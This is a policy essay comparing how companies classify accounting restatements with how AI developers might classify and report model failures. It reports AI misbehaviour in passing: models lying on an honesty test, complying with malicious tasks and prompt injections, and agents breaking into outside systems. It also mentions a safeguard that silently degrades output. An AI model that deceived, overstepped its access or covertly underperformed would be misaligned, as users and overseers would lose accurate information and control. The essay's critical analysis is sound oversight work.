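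Claude's result belongs in the major class if the study reflects normal use. In one answer, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. A voter who knew that a third of its answers were unreliable would have checked with the election office. Copilot's result is major for the same reason. ChatGPT's is harder to classify. Most people already know that chatbots make mistakes, so a developer could argue that a reasonable voter would have checked anyway. That argument is weaker for registration deadlines than for most subjects, because voters may not get a second chance.

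Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the study used the interface meant for software developers. The nonprofit replied that it had obtained comparable results on Claude's website (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR). If the website results hold up, Anthropic's objection would not change the failure's severity class.

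A correction notice would again require a false claim. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* stated that the company had continued to improve the information people get about elections, and that it would work with the nonprofit Democracy Works to display reliable voting information. The study's error rate of one in ten does not disprove either statement, because neither includes a figure and ChatGPT could have been worse before. If OpenAI had promised that 99 percent of its answers about voting deadlines would be correct, the study could have shown that this was false while there was still time to warn voters.

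## Why companies choose revisions over full restatements

When a rule sorts errors into classes, the company that made the error usually decides first which class applies. Accounting has worked this way for two decades. A reissuance brings a public warning and can cost executives part of their pay. Several researchers have tried to determine whether companies choose revisions because the errors are small or because executives want to avoid a reissuance.

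### How common revisions are

Revisions rose from 32 percent of restatements in 2005 to 77 percent in 2017, according to Audit Analytics data cited in Sinha's *Investors’ Reactions to Revision Restatements* (2019). Much of this rise may reflect a drop in reissuances rather than companies switching to revisions. Reissuances fell by more than 80 percent after 2005, according to Virginia Tech's *Andrew Acito Quoted in Wall Street Journal*. If companies had issued 68 reissuances and 32 revisions in 2005, an 80 percent fall in reissuances would raise revisions to 70 percent of the total even if the number of revisions stayed the same.

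Companies may still have moved some errors into a lower class. Catch-up adjustments do not count as restatements, so errors corrected that way are missing from these figures. Acito and colleagues counted 243 revisions and catch-up adjustments in 2009, 535 in 2014 and 429 in 2015.

Reissuances fell from 28 percent of restatements in 2013 to 18 percent in 2019, then rose to 38 percent in 2022, according to Mayer Brown's summary of a study by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms. The Center could not tell whether the rise was a new trend or an interruption of the earlier decline.

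Part of the reversal may come from special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs), which are shell companies that raise money on the stock market to buy a private business. The Center left out 1,155 restatements that SPACs made after the SEC's 2021 statement on how to account for certain securities. But SPACs kept restating for other reasons. In 2022 and 2023, their annual-report restatements were twice as likely to be reissuances as those of other domestic companies, according to Ideagen's *Annual Report (Form 10-K) Restatements*. Clients of two audit firms, Marcum and BF Borgers, also had an unusually high reissuance rate of 72 percent.

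Companies made 391 restatements in 2025, down from 477 the year before and the second-lowest number in 20 years, according to Ideagen's *Financial restatements report*. Ideagen's summary does not divide that total by type. The latest overall split comes from the Center and covers 2022, when revisions still made up 62 percent of restatements.

### Revisions that look material

In *Reporting misstatements as revisions* (2023), accounting researcher Rachel Thompson tested whether companies were using revisions for errors that should have led to a reissuance. Thompson called a revision "suspect" if it met at least one common criterion for materiality, and 29 percent of revisions were suspect by that measure.

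The method goes back to her dissertation, *Revisions Versus Restatements* (Thompson, 2017), which covered 1,237 revisions and 1,239 reissuances from August 2004 to the end of 2015. One of its size criteria was whether an error exceeded both 5 percent of a year's pre-tax income and 1 percent of that year's revenue. Most of the criteria not based on size came from Bulletin 99, such as whether the error had turned a loss into a profit or hidden a missed forecast. Thompson added one of her own, whether the error affected a core account (an important type of revenue or expense).

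The share of suspect revisions differs between versions of the study. It was 38 percent in the dissertation and 45 percent in a 2019 working paper, which Thompson summarized in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Conceal Material Misstatements by Reporting Revisions Rather than Restatements?*. An abstract catalogued under the same year, *Reporting Misstatements as Revisions* (Thompson, 2019), gives about one third. Neither summary explains the difference, but the choice of criteria probably has a large effect on the share. In the dissertation, 24 percent of revisions affected a core account and only 6 percent exceeded the annual size threshold, so tightening the core-account criterion alone could have lowered the total by many percentage points.

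A suspect revision may still have been the right choice. Bulletin 99's considerations don't automatically make an error material, and a company may have had good reasons to decide that one of them did not matter. The criteria are still informative, since 85 percent of the reissuances in the dissertation met at least one of them. But they are more useful for identifying revisions that deserve a second look than for estimating how many companies broke the rules.

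### Executives' pay and the choice of correction

Thompson's stronger evidence concerns clawbacks, which are policies for recovering pay that was based on wrong figures. During the period she studied, these policies typically applied to reissuances but not revisions, so an executive could keep a bonus if the company judged the error immaterial.

Companies were 15 to 29 percent more likely to report a suspect revision when a reissuance could trigger a clawback of their managers' pay. The link was clearest when the policy allowed recovery without proof of misconduct and when the correction significantly reduced past profit. An honest judgment about whether investors would care about an error should not depend on whether the clawback policy requires misconduct, so the size of the errors alone does not easily explain this pattern.

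The working paper reported a much starker difference. Among errors that met at least one criterion, companies with clawback policies chose a revision 70.1 percent of the time, compared with 26.8 percent for companies without them. The gap probably overstates the policies' effect, since clawback policies and revisions both became more common over the same years. In the dissertation, Thompson controlled for the year, the industry and the measured size of the error, and still found a link between clawback policies and revisions.

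She also looked at where managers had the most room for judgment. A company would struggle to persuade its auditor that an error above the usual size thresholds was immaterial, but it could more easily make that case for an error that met only a qualitative criterion. Such errors made up 80 percent of the suspect revisions and 41 percent of the comparable reissuances. That difference alone could mean that companies revise smaller errors, but the link with clawbacks was also stronger for these errors, as it would be if executives used their discretion to protect their pay.

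The companies did not receive their clawback policies at random, so some unmeasured difference between them could still explain the result. An experiment avoids that problem. Thompson cites one by Pyzoha (2015), in which executives facing a significant clawback were less likely to agree to a restatement when a lower-quality auditor proposed it. The participants had no real bonuses to lose, but the finding is consistent with the company data.

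Pay can also affect the decision in ways other than clawbacks. In *The Association between Executive Pay Structure and the Transparency of Restatement Disclosures*, Hogan and Jonas (2016) studied 1,178 restatements from 2004 to 2013. Companies were less likely to announce a restatement on Form 8-K when stock and options made up a larger share of top executives' pay. Executives with a lot of stock lose money when the share price falls, whether or not the company has a clawback policy. Companies were more likely to use the form when the chief executive and the chief financial officer had different pay structures. Perhaps one of them then had less reason to go along with a quiet correction, although Hogan and Jonas could not observe their discussions.

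### How investors reacted to revisions

If suspect revisions were material, investors should have reacted to them. Thompson tested this by estimating how each company's shares would normally have moved with the market, then comparing that with how they actually moved after the company disclosed the revision.

In the dissertation, she found that share prices did not react to either suspect or other revisions in the first three days. But over about a month, shares in companies with suspect revisions fell 1.6 percent more than expected, and three quarters of that decline came after the first three days. Shares in the other companies did significantly better. Investors may have needed time to find the corrections and work out what they meant. Sinha found that only 43 percent of a sample of 151 revisions reconciled the old figures with the corrected ones.

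Plenty of other news can affect a share price in a month. Thompson controlled for surprises in earnings announced at the same time, but could not control for everything. Investors could also have been reacting to what the error revealed about the company. Sinha cites research by Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, who found that companies making revisions were more likely to have further errors and serious weaknesses in their financial controls. So a small error could be bad news even if it was not material to the old accounts.

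Thompson also compared suspect revisions with reissuances that met her criteria. In the 2017 version of her study, reissuances drew a stronger reaction even after she controlled for the severity of the error. In the later working paper, the difference disappeared once she added controls, and she took this as further evidence that companies had misclassified some errors. Because the result differs between versions, it only weakly supports that conclusion.

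### The arguments companies gave the SEC

Acito and colleagues studied 108 explanations in which companies defended errors that were often far above 5 percent of earnings. The companies had to explain why a reasonable investor would not have cared about the errors.

| Argument | Share of the 108 cases |
|---|---|
| The error had little or no effect on key business measures | 47% |
| Earnings, or another figure used for comparison, were abnormally low in that period | 31% |
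| The error had little effect on earnings measures outside the accounting standards | 22% |
| The error involved no cash | 19% |
| The share price did not react to the error, or to a similar one at another company | 17% |
| The auditor agreed that the error was immaterial | 9% |

Investors may well ignore an error that only moves an amount from one line to another. The lack of a share price reaction is a weaker argument, because companies disclose these corrections inconspicuously and, according to Thompson's evidence, investors can take weeks to respond.

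The argument about low earnings is legitimate in principle, since any error is a larger percentage of earnings in a bad year. Companies made this claim about 69 quarters or years, and Acito and colleagues compared earnings in each with the company's average over the previous three years. In 15 cases, earnings were at or above that average. Three of those companies were close to breaking even, which the SEC accepts as a mitigating circumstance, so 12 claims, or 17 percent, looked suspect. When the researchers instead compared each period with the ones just before and after it, the share rose to 26 percent. The SEC disputed none of these claims.

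In about 40 percent of the explanations, the company conceded that at least one of Bulletin 99's considerations applied. Companies most often conceded that they could have measured the item precisely, which makes an error harder to excuse than a poor estimate. Eight companies acknowledged that the error had increased managers' pay but still judged it immaterial.

The companies did not appear to hide the periods with the largest errors. For 29 revisions, the researchers had independent data on how much the error had affected each period. The error exceeded 5 percent of earnings in about half of the periods that companies discussed in their letters, and in about half of those they left out. Managers were mostly open about the size of an error, though they sometimes exaggerated the excuse for it.

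However, the companies were answering direct questions from the SEC. The SEC requested explanations for only about 4 percent of the revisions and catch-up adjustments in the database, and almost no company had given investors a detailed argument when it first disclosed the error. A company may also have improved its analysis after the SEC's letter, although auditors normally require documentation when the company makes the decision.

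### Self-interest, smaller errors and lenient auditors

The most favorable explanation for the growth of revisions is that companies got better at catching errors early. The Center for Audit Quality suggested that improved internal controls might be responsible. Thompson cites Tan and Young (2015), who found that companies making revisions were more profitable and better governed than those making reissuances, and concluded that managers were generally reporting in good faith. She replies that an average across all revisions would conceal a minority that were not reported in good faith.

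Most accounting errors seem to be honest. In a letter to the SEC, Fang (2021) reported that unintentional misstatements affected 2.75 percent of companies' quarterly results from 1996 to 2005, while intentional ones affected 1.21 percent. But an executive can have a selfish reason to correct even an honest mistake quietly. Fang also found that manipulation was harder to detect in industries where honest errors were common, and argued that tighter rules on disclosing errors could therefore discourage manipulation.

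Auditors and regulators may have encouraged revisions too. Excluding years with unusually low earnings, Acito and colleagues found errors above 5 percent of earnings in 12.2 percent of the past years that companies corrected by revision, but in only 1.9 percent of the current years that absorbed a catch-up adjustment. A partner at one of the four largest audit firms confirmed to the researchers that auditors were more lenient about past years, and attributed this to the SEC's wish for fewer formal restatements. An SEC advisory committee had worried in 2008 that too many small restatements were confusing investors. Thompson found that companies made more use of their discretion to revise after the committee's report, which could reflect either opportunism or compliance with what the regulator seemed to want.

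The trend figures cannot distinguish between these explanations, because each would lead to fewer reissuances. The SEC letters show companies' arguments but not their motives. Thompson's comparison of companies with and without clawbacks comes closest to isolating a motive. Most revisions were probably classified correctly, since 71 percent met none of the criteria in the published study, but executives' pay appears to have influenced some borderline decisions.

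### The 2022 clawback rule

In 2010, Congress ordered the SEC to require clawback policies at listed companies. The SEC first proposed a rule that covered only errors material to past accounts, but reconsidered after critics warned that companies might be misjudging materiality to avoid recovering pay. The SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2022) cites Thompson's working paper as one source of that concern.

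The SEC's final clawback rule covers both reissuances and revisions. SEC staff had predicted that including revisions would probably reduce managers' incentive to choose them over reissuances, according to Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Final Rules on Compensation Clawbacks*. A company must recover excess pay from current and former executive officers even if nobody did anything wrong, and the stock exchange can delist a company that does not comply.

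Catch-up adjustments remain outside the SEC's clawback rule. According to Covington's *SEC Requires Clawback Policies* (2022), the SEC excluded them because they do not revise accounts the company has already published, as a restatement does. Crowe's *Accounting restatement* confirms that these adjustments do not require a company to recover any pay.

Suppose Tarrow Pumps pays its executives a combined bonus of $1 million in any year when pre-tax profit reaches $198 million. It reported $200 million a year but had earned only $196 million, so the executives should have received no bonus. The rule reaches back three years, and Tarrow has not yet paid the bonus for year 5, so they could have to return $2 million for years 3 and 4.

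| How Tarrow corrects the error | Executives repay under a policy limited to reissuances | Executives repay under the SEC's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reissuance | $2 million | $2 million |
| Revision | Nothing | $2 million |
| Catch-up adjustment | Nothing | Nothing |

Under the older kind of policy, the executives would save $2 million by persuading the auditor to accept a revision. Under the SEC's rule, they would need a catch-up adjustment to save that money, and Tarrow could not easily justify one because the charge would distort year 5's profit. But if the software had missed only $1 million a year and the bonus target had been $199.5 million, a catch-up adjustment would have reduced year 5's profit by only 2 percent. The executives could plausibly argue for it, with $2 million still at stake.

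The materiality test offers some protection here. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Adopts Dodd-Frank Executive Compensation Clawback Rules* reports that the SEC's Munter said a significant effect on executives' pay makes a reissuance more likely. An auditor could use that argument to reject a quiet correction of Tarrow's error. But eight companies had told the SEC about such an effect and still called their errors immaterial.

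Latham & Watkins' *Is the SEC Clawback Rule Unlawful* argues that the rule goes beyond the statute, which requires clawbacks only after a restatement due to "material noncompliance." The errors behind revisions are immaterial to each past period, but the SEC can reply that without a revision, they would distort the current accounts.

### What has happened since the rule took effect

Companies must now mark on the cover of their annual report whether the report corrects an error in earlier accounts, and whether that correction required them to analyze executives' pay. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from the National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026), and the 2026 figures come from Ervine (2026), in *Clawbacks*.

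| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies marking an error correction | 289 | 235 | 142 |
| Companies marking a pay recovery analysis | 53 | 90 | 57 |
| Companies reporting a clawback | 2 | 8 | 4 |

Companies reported 142 corrections in the first half of 2026, down from 169 in the same months of 2025 and 206 in 2024. The rule may have little to do with this decline. In May 2024 the SEC sanctioned the audit firm BF Borgers, and new auditors who re-examined its clients' accounts found errors that probably raised that year's total. Some corrections also first appear in quarterly reports, which have no such boxes.

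These figures cannot show whether executives have changed their behavior. The boxes do not separate reissuances from revisions, and companies leave them blank for catch-up adjustments, so a fall in marked corrections could mean either fewer errors or more catch-up adjustments. A better test would compare the number of catch-up adjustments before and after the rule, especially at companies where a small correction would have cost executives a bonus. The rise in reissuances by 2022 is not evidence that the rule worked, because the SEC did not approve the exchanges' clawback standards until June 2023.

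Earlier research on voluntary clawbacks has the same ambiguity. The SEC cited studies finding that companies restated less often after adopting clawbacks, and treated this as a sign of better reporting. But some of the decline could have come from companies choosing less visible corrections. Better reporting probably played a part, because the studies also found that share prices responded more strongly to these companies' reported earnings. Relabeling errors would not obviously have that effect.

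### Consequences that depend on the class

When a penalty applies to only one class of error, companies have a reason to classify errors as less serious. The SEC's rule now applies clawbacks to both reissuances and revisions, but not to catch-up adjustments, which gives companies a reason to treat a revision as a catch-up adjustment. This may be harder to do, because a catch-up adjustment must also be immaterial to the current year, but the incentive remains because even a small error can cost executives a large bonus.

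A rule could instead base recovery on the corrected figure. If the correct profit would have produced a smaller bonus, executives would repay the difference whatever form the correction took. But companies would have to check how even trivial errors affected pay, and executives could still benefit from leaving an error uncorrected. *Revealing Corporate Financial Misreporting* (Curtis, Donelson and Hopkins, 2019) examines companies that appeared to have backdated stock options by pretending to have granted them on an earlier day when the share price was lower. Nearly nine in ten of the companies whose backdating seemed material never restated their accounts. Those that did were more likely to have a chief financial officer who had not been involved in the backdating.

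The classes proposed earlier for AI failures would create similar incentives. If a developer faced a fine for a major correction but not for a minor one, it would have an incentive to conclude that no reasonable user would have acted differently. Extending the fine to minor corrections would encourage the developer to record the failure only in its internal log, where customers would never see it. The developer would gain less from choosing a lower class if the fine were based on the number of additional dangerous answers.

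## How AI developers could avoid a reporting threshold

An executive who wanted to keep a bonus could press for an accounting error to be classed as a milder type of correction. AI developers would have more ways to stay below a reporting threshold, because they choose their own tests, write their own safety limits and hold most of the evidence. Some of these ways already appear in developers' published documents, while others are inferred from older industries.

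| Route | At AI developers | In other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a flattering denominator | Published figures that depend heavily on the choice | Some companies exaggerated how low their earnings had been |
| Splitting one failure into several | No known case | Companies measured each year's accounting error separately while the total grew |
| Calling a correction a routine update | Several cases | Online platforms often change policies with little notice |
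| Assigning the failure to an internal or test model | A gap in the law, but no known relabeling | No close parallel |
| Not investigating far enough | Missing test results, with no proof of intent | A robotaxi company left the worst fact out of a crash report |
| Rewriting safety thresholds | Several cases, mostly in public | Listed companies cannot write their own accounting standards |

The middle column records what developers did. It does not establish a motive, and most of the cases have a possible innocent explanation.

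### Choosing a flattering denominator

Under xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), a Grok model is safe enough to release if it answers less than 5 percent of restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI did not specify whether the questions should include attempts to trick the model. Its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) suggests that this matters a great deal. A filter that screens questions before the model answers them missed 3 percent of restricted biology questions, but it missed 20 percent when testers added a prompt injection, which is text written to hijack an AI system's instructions. These rates are only roughly comparable with the 5 percent limit, because the model may refuse a question that the filter has missed.

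Leaving out an earlier result can also make a new one look better. On AgentHarm, a test of whether a model will carry out malicious tasks such as fraud, Grok 4.1's reasoning version complied 14 percent of the time. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that Grok 4.20 complied 30 percent of the time. In another test, the success rate of prompt injections rose from 5 to 33 percent. The newer card's table of these results has no column for earlier models, so a reader has to open the older card to see the decline. xAI may have changed how it ran the tests, and it disclosed a different decline elsewhere in the card. Its omissions also don't consistently make the new model look better, since it compared Grok 4.20's honesty with Grok 4's instead of Grok 4.1's, which made the improvement look smaller.

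A small percentage of total traffic can hide a large effect on a few customers. Anthropic built safeguards into Claude Fable 5 that make the model less effective at certain work without telling the user. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the company's estimate that the safeguards would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. If those organizations used the model as much as the average customer, the safeguards would affect roughly 30 percent or more of their traffic, which readers can calculate only because Anthropic gave both figures.

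A rule could fix the denominators in advance and require a developer that changes a test to report results from the old and new versions together once. The drawback is that developers would sometimes have to spend money running old tests that are no longer useful. For example, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the results no longer show whether the risk is low.

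### Splitting one failure into several

California's definition of catastrophic risk counts deaths and losses "arising from a single incident." Suppose a model stole $150 million from each of ten banks. The total would be $1.5 billion, above the state's $1 billion threshold, but the developer could argue that these were ten incidents. No AI developer is known to have made this argument. The concern comes from the wording of the law and from accounting, where some companies considered only each year's new error rather than the accumulated total.

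The SEC's cyber rule prevents companies from avoiding disclosure by counting related incidents separately, because it defines an incident to include "a series of related unauthorized occurrences." An AI rule could similarly require developers to add up related failures over a year and classify the total.

It is hard to decide which failures are related enough to count as one. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, took over a German wiki and were involved in the RubyGems incident, all within a few months. A regulator could treat these as one failure if the common cause was poor monitoring of agents. But almost any two failures of a model have something in common, so a broad rule would combine a year of unrelated mistakes into one very large incident. Counting together only failures of the same safeguard on the same kind of request would be more workable. Even then, the developer would have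 to search its records for earlier cases each time it found a new one.

### Calling a correction a routine update

xAI found an error much like that of the hypothetical developer with the faulty scoring script. While testing Grok 4.1, it discovered that the refusal rates in its previous model cards were wrong because it had run only the English requests from a test containing several thousand harmful requests in six languages. xAI explained this in two sentences about its methods in the Grok 4.1 card and warned that the new results were not comparable with the old.

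xAI did not list the affected cards or give corrected figures for the older models. The error probably affected xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which used the same test and reported that the model answered 0 percent of harmful requests. Grok 4.1 answered 5 to 7 percent when xAI used all six languages, although some of that difference may come from the models themselves. xAI deserves credit for admitting the mistake. But a company making even a revision restatement would have printed the corrected figures for earlier periods.

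Developers can also describe a new model as an update to an old one. In February 2026, Google upgraded Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The upgrade scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new safety evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance." A spokesperson told the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson added that Google had done further safety tests. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, inferred that the public had been using Gemini 3.1 Pro for seven days before Google published the card.

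Edits to safety frameworks are better documented than edits to system cards. Zhu found that developers often failed to identify material changes to their frameworks, and one of Anthropic's early promises seems to have lapsed this way. In 2023 the company said it would define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without publicly defining ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

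Automatic tracking of system cards mostly picks up trivial edits. In September 2026, ConductAtlas (2026), a website that monitors companies' documents, logged edits to OpenAI's cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 that changed only links and lists of related articles. It also reported that OpenAI had removed a reference to the Hugging Face incident from its governance framework, but the reference was probably in a similar list. When OpenAI made a substantive addition to the GPT-5.5 card in April, it put a dated note on the page, which ConductAtlas also captured. None of these records shows a developer secretly changing a test result.

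A public version history would make such a change much harder to hide. Developers would keep every old version online, date each change and mark the ones that affect a safety claim, so that readers could skip trivial edits such as fixes to broken links. This is probably the cheapest of the counter-rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) already lists six dated versions, and Open Terms Archive, a public project, checks 56 policy documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day. The project's *Study* (2026) noted that internet platforms often update their terms with little or no notice.

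However, a version history records only changes to the model card's text, so it won't show a change in the model's behavior if the card stays the same. Repeated outside testing can catch some of those changes. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models from OpenAI and DeepSeek about more than 400 social issues over time and detected policy changes that the companies had not announced.

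### Assigning the failure to an internal or test model

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed how little the law required when the models responsible were in testing. A developer could exploit this by attributing a failure to a prototype even if its public model had the same flaw. No developer is known to have done so.

When reporting is voluntary, the developer decides which internal models to cover. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports that include internal models when the company decides they could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcomed this because no other frontier developer explained its decisions about internal models in a structured way.

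To make the threshold harder to avoid, a rule could require developers to test a public model for any failure found in a test model that shares its weights, training method or safeguards, and to keep the result. The extra test would usually cost little compared with monitoring every model during training, which OpenAI asked California to require in August. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported OpenAI's statement that its own tighter controls had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told the reporter that such requirements could protect large developers from smaller rivals but might be necessary.

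### Not investigating far enough

If a duty to report begins when a developer discovers a failure, the developer has a reason not to look very hard. It is difficult to prove that a company deliberately avoided testing, because a missing test looks the same whether the company was avoiding bad news or had other priorities.

Grok 4.20 has a mode in which several AI agents work together. xAI did not report an honesty score for this mode, explaining that the test interferes with the agents' instructions. That technical reason is plausible, but without a score nobody outside the company can tell whether the mode meets xAI's own limit on dishonesty. xAI also reported no multi-agent results for malicious tasks or prompt injections in the model card, and did not explain why.

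Under the SEC's cyber rule, a company must decide whether an incident is material "without unreasonable delay after discovery," according to *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Director Erik Gerding Offers Guidance* (Mueller, Kim and colleagues, 2024). Because this limit applies only after discovery, it does little about a company that never looks for incidents.

A company can also investigate, learn the worst fact and leave it out of its report. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, did this in 2023. On October 2, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The Cruise car did not detect that she was underneath it, and it then tried to pull over, dragging her more than 20 feet.

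The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but technical problems kept that part from playing. Cruise's written report that afternoon also omitted the dragging, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but omitted the dragging again from the report it filed ten days after the crash, then disclosed it in an updated report the following month. Cruise maintained that it had conducted a reasonable, good-faith review, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter, but it later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record to influence the investigation.

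SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024) reported that California's Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500. Cruise also agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and accept at least two years of closer supervision, according to Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA*. It paid a further $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year agreement that let prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise broke the terms. The business consequences were much larger than these penalties. Fortune (2024) reported that California suspended Cruise's license to operate driverless cars, the company's leaders left and it cut about a quarter of its staff, although the crash itself contributed to those losses.

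Cruise's case supports requiring developers to correct incomplete reports. The three state AI laws let developers amend their reports but don't require it. Developers could also have a separate duty to investigate after specific signals, such as a security alert, a credible report from an outside researcher or a sharp rise in complaints. The developer would record what it checked and concluded, and the law would treat it as knowing whatever a reasonable investigation would have found.

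Most alerts turn out to be harmless, so this duty could take a lot of work. It could also give developers a reason to set up fewer alerts. The rule would therefore need to require a minimum level of monitoring.

### Rewriting the company's own safety thresholds

In August 2025, xAI committed not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers when asked neutrally. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time. In the model card, xAI wrote that the result did not raise serious concerns because the model was for coding and xAI did not expect wide use as a general assistant. It also acknowledged in the card that people could use the model for general chat. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that xAI had not directly acknowledged breaking its own limit.

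Grok 4.1's reasoning version then scored 49 percent, just under the limit. On a test of 1,000 questions, that result is consistent with a true rate between about 46 and 52 percent, so it is only weak evidence that the model's true rate was under the limit. It also does not show that xAI aimed for the limit. Researchers usually look for such targeting across large numbers of companies. In France, for example, stricter labor rules begin at 50 employees, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found that unusually many companies had just under 50. Developers have probably published too few scores against fixed limits for a similar study of AI.

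For Grok 4.20, xAI reported a rate of 27 percent on a "modified version" of the test, without describing the modification. It printed this next to the same Grok 4 score it had published before the change. The model may have become more honest, but readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the modified test.

OpenAI reinterpreted a threshold without rewriting it. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging work. OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has no definitive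 test for that ability and relied on proxy measures. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI did not find the documents ambiguous.

Anthropic changed its thresholds openly. In February 2026 it dropped the implied promise to pause development if it could not keep risks acceptably low. It also removed a threshold for models that could do the job of an entry-level AI researcher, and kept only the threshold for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one year. If a model had reached the old threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic said the reason for the change was that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold.

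Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, described in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities." He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions. Clawbacks put similar pressure on executives choosing between a revision and a reissuance. Karnofsky argued that companies can assess risks more honestly when a bad result does not automatically trigger a drastic penalty. Williams and Freund largely accepted this reasoning, but warned that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks and was still evaluating its own work.

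Anthropic also has a separate framework for complying with SB 53. Gallagher criticized it as much thinner than the voluntary policy, but according to Anthropic, it covers some risks that the new voluntary policy no longer lists, including cyberattacks and nuclear weapons.

California's main protection is its requirement that large developers publish and justify such changes. A stronger rule would judge each model by the thresholds in force when its testing began, and require the developer to report one more result under the old threshold after any change. Under this rule, xAI would have had to publish Grok 4.20's score on the original honesty test. The drawback is that a badly written threshold would stay in use for one more model, and Karnofsky warned that people faced with an unreasonable commitment tend to satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. But reporting an old measurement is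 much less drastic than pausing development.

### Voluntary filings and the risk of trivial reports

American companies already choose between a mandatory and a voluntary category when they disclose a cyberattack. They must report material incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, and they can report anything else they think investors should know under Item 8.01.

At first, companies overused Item 1.05, the mandatory category. About a dozen filed under it in the first months after the cyber rule took effect in December 2023, including some that had not confirmed a material effect and some that later found none. Mondaq's *SEC Clarifies Confusion Concerning Cybersecurity Incident Reporting* attributed this partly to fear of being faulted for late reporting. In May 2024, the director of the SEC's corporate disclosure division encouraged companies to use another item, such as 8.01, for incidents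 that were immaterial or not yet assessed (Gerding (2024), in *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents*). The statement had no legal force (Columbia Law School, 2024), but companies appear to have followed it. From April 2024 to early 2025, 26 companies disclosed incidents under Item 8.01 and 15 under Item 1.05, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025).

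Some of the 26 companies may have chosen Item 8.01 to avoid calling an incident material. The totals cannot show whether any did, because a company following the SEC's advice would have made the same filing. The choice affects readers because filings under Item 1.05 tend to contain more detail about the affected systems and data. Strauss and colleagues found that companies also report most effects of AI under Item 8.01, and took this as a sign that the companies were unsure where to report them.

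The early cyber filings support the objection that strict rules produce too many trivial reports. There were only a dozen of these filings, but AI developers find failures far more often than most companies suffer cyberattacks. If a regulator punished developers every time they wrongly classed a failure as minor, they would protect themselves by calling every failure major, and customers would stop reading the notices.

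A milder check would require the developer to record its reasons each time it classifies a failure as minor and keep them on file, without publishing anything extra. A company with 2,000 minor failures a year, spending two hours on each explanation, would need about two full-time employees, which a frontier developer could easily afford. The greater risk is that staff would paste the same paragraph into every file. Failures small enough for the internal log should need no explanation, and one explanation could cover a hundred similar failures if the developer had added them together before deciding that they were minor.

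## Setting the reporting deadline

A developer can accept that a failure is serious and still take months to tell anyone. A reporting deadline sets the event that starts the clock, the time allowed after it, and the updates the developer must give after its first notice. The choice of starting event can matter more than the time allowed.

### One failure, three due dates

Suppose a developer's system card states that a filter blocks requests for help with biological weapons. On Monday, March 1, 2027, monitoring software flags an unusual number of answers that the filter should have stopped. The software often raises false alarms, so nobody looks until Thursday, March 11, when an engineer reads 200 of the answers and finds that 60 are dangerous. On Friday, April 9, her team traces the fault to an update that switched off the filter for any request with an attached file.

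| Event that starts the clock | Date | Notice due after 72 hours | Notice due after 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alert | March 1 | March 4 | March 16 |
| Reasonable belief | March 11 | March 14 | March 26 |
| Confirmed cause | April 9 | April 12 | April 24 |

Changing the event that starts the clock moves the due date by up to 39 days, while changing the time allowed moves it by 12. A 72-hour limit that starts when the cause is confirmed sets a later due date than a 15-day limit that starts from a reasonable belief.

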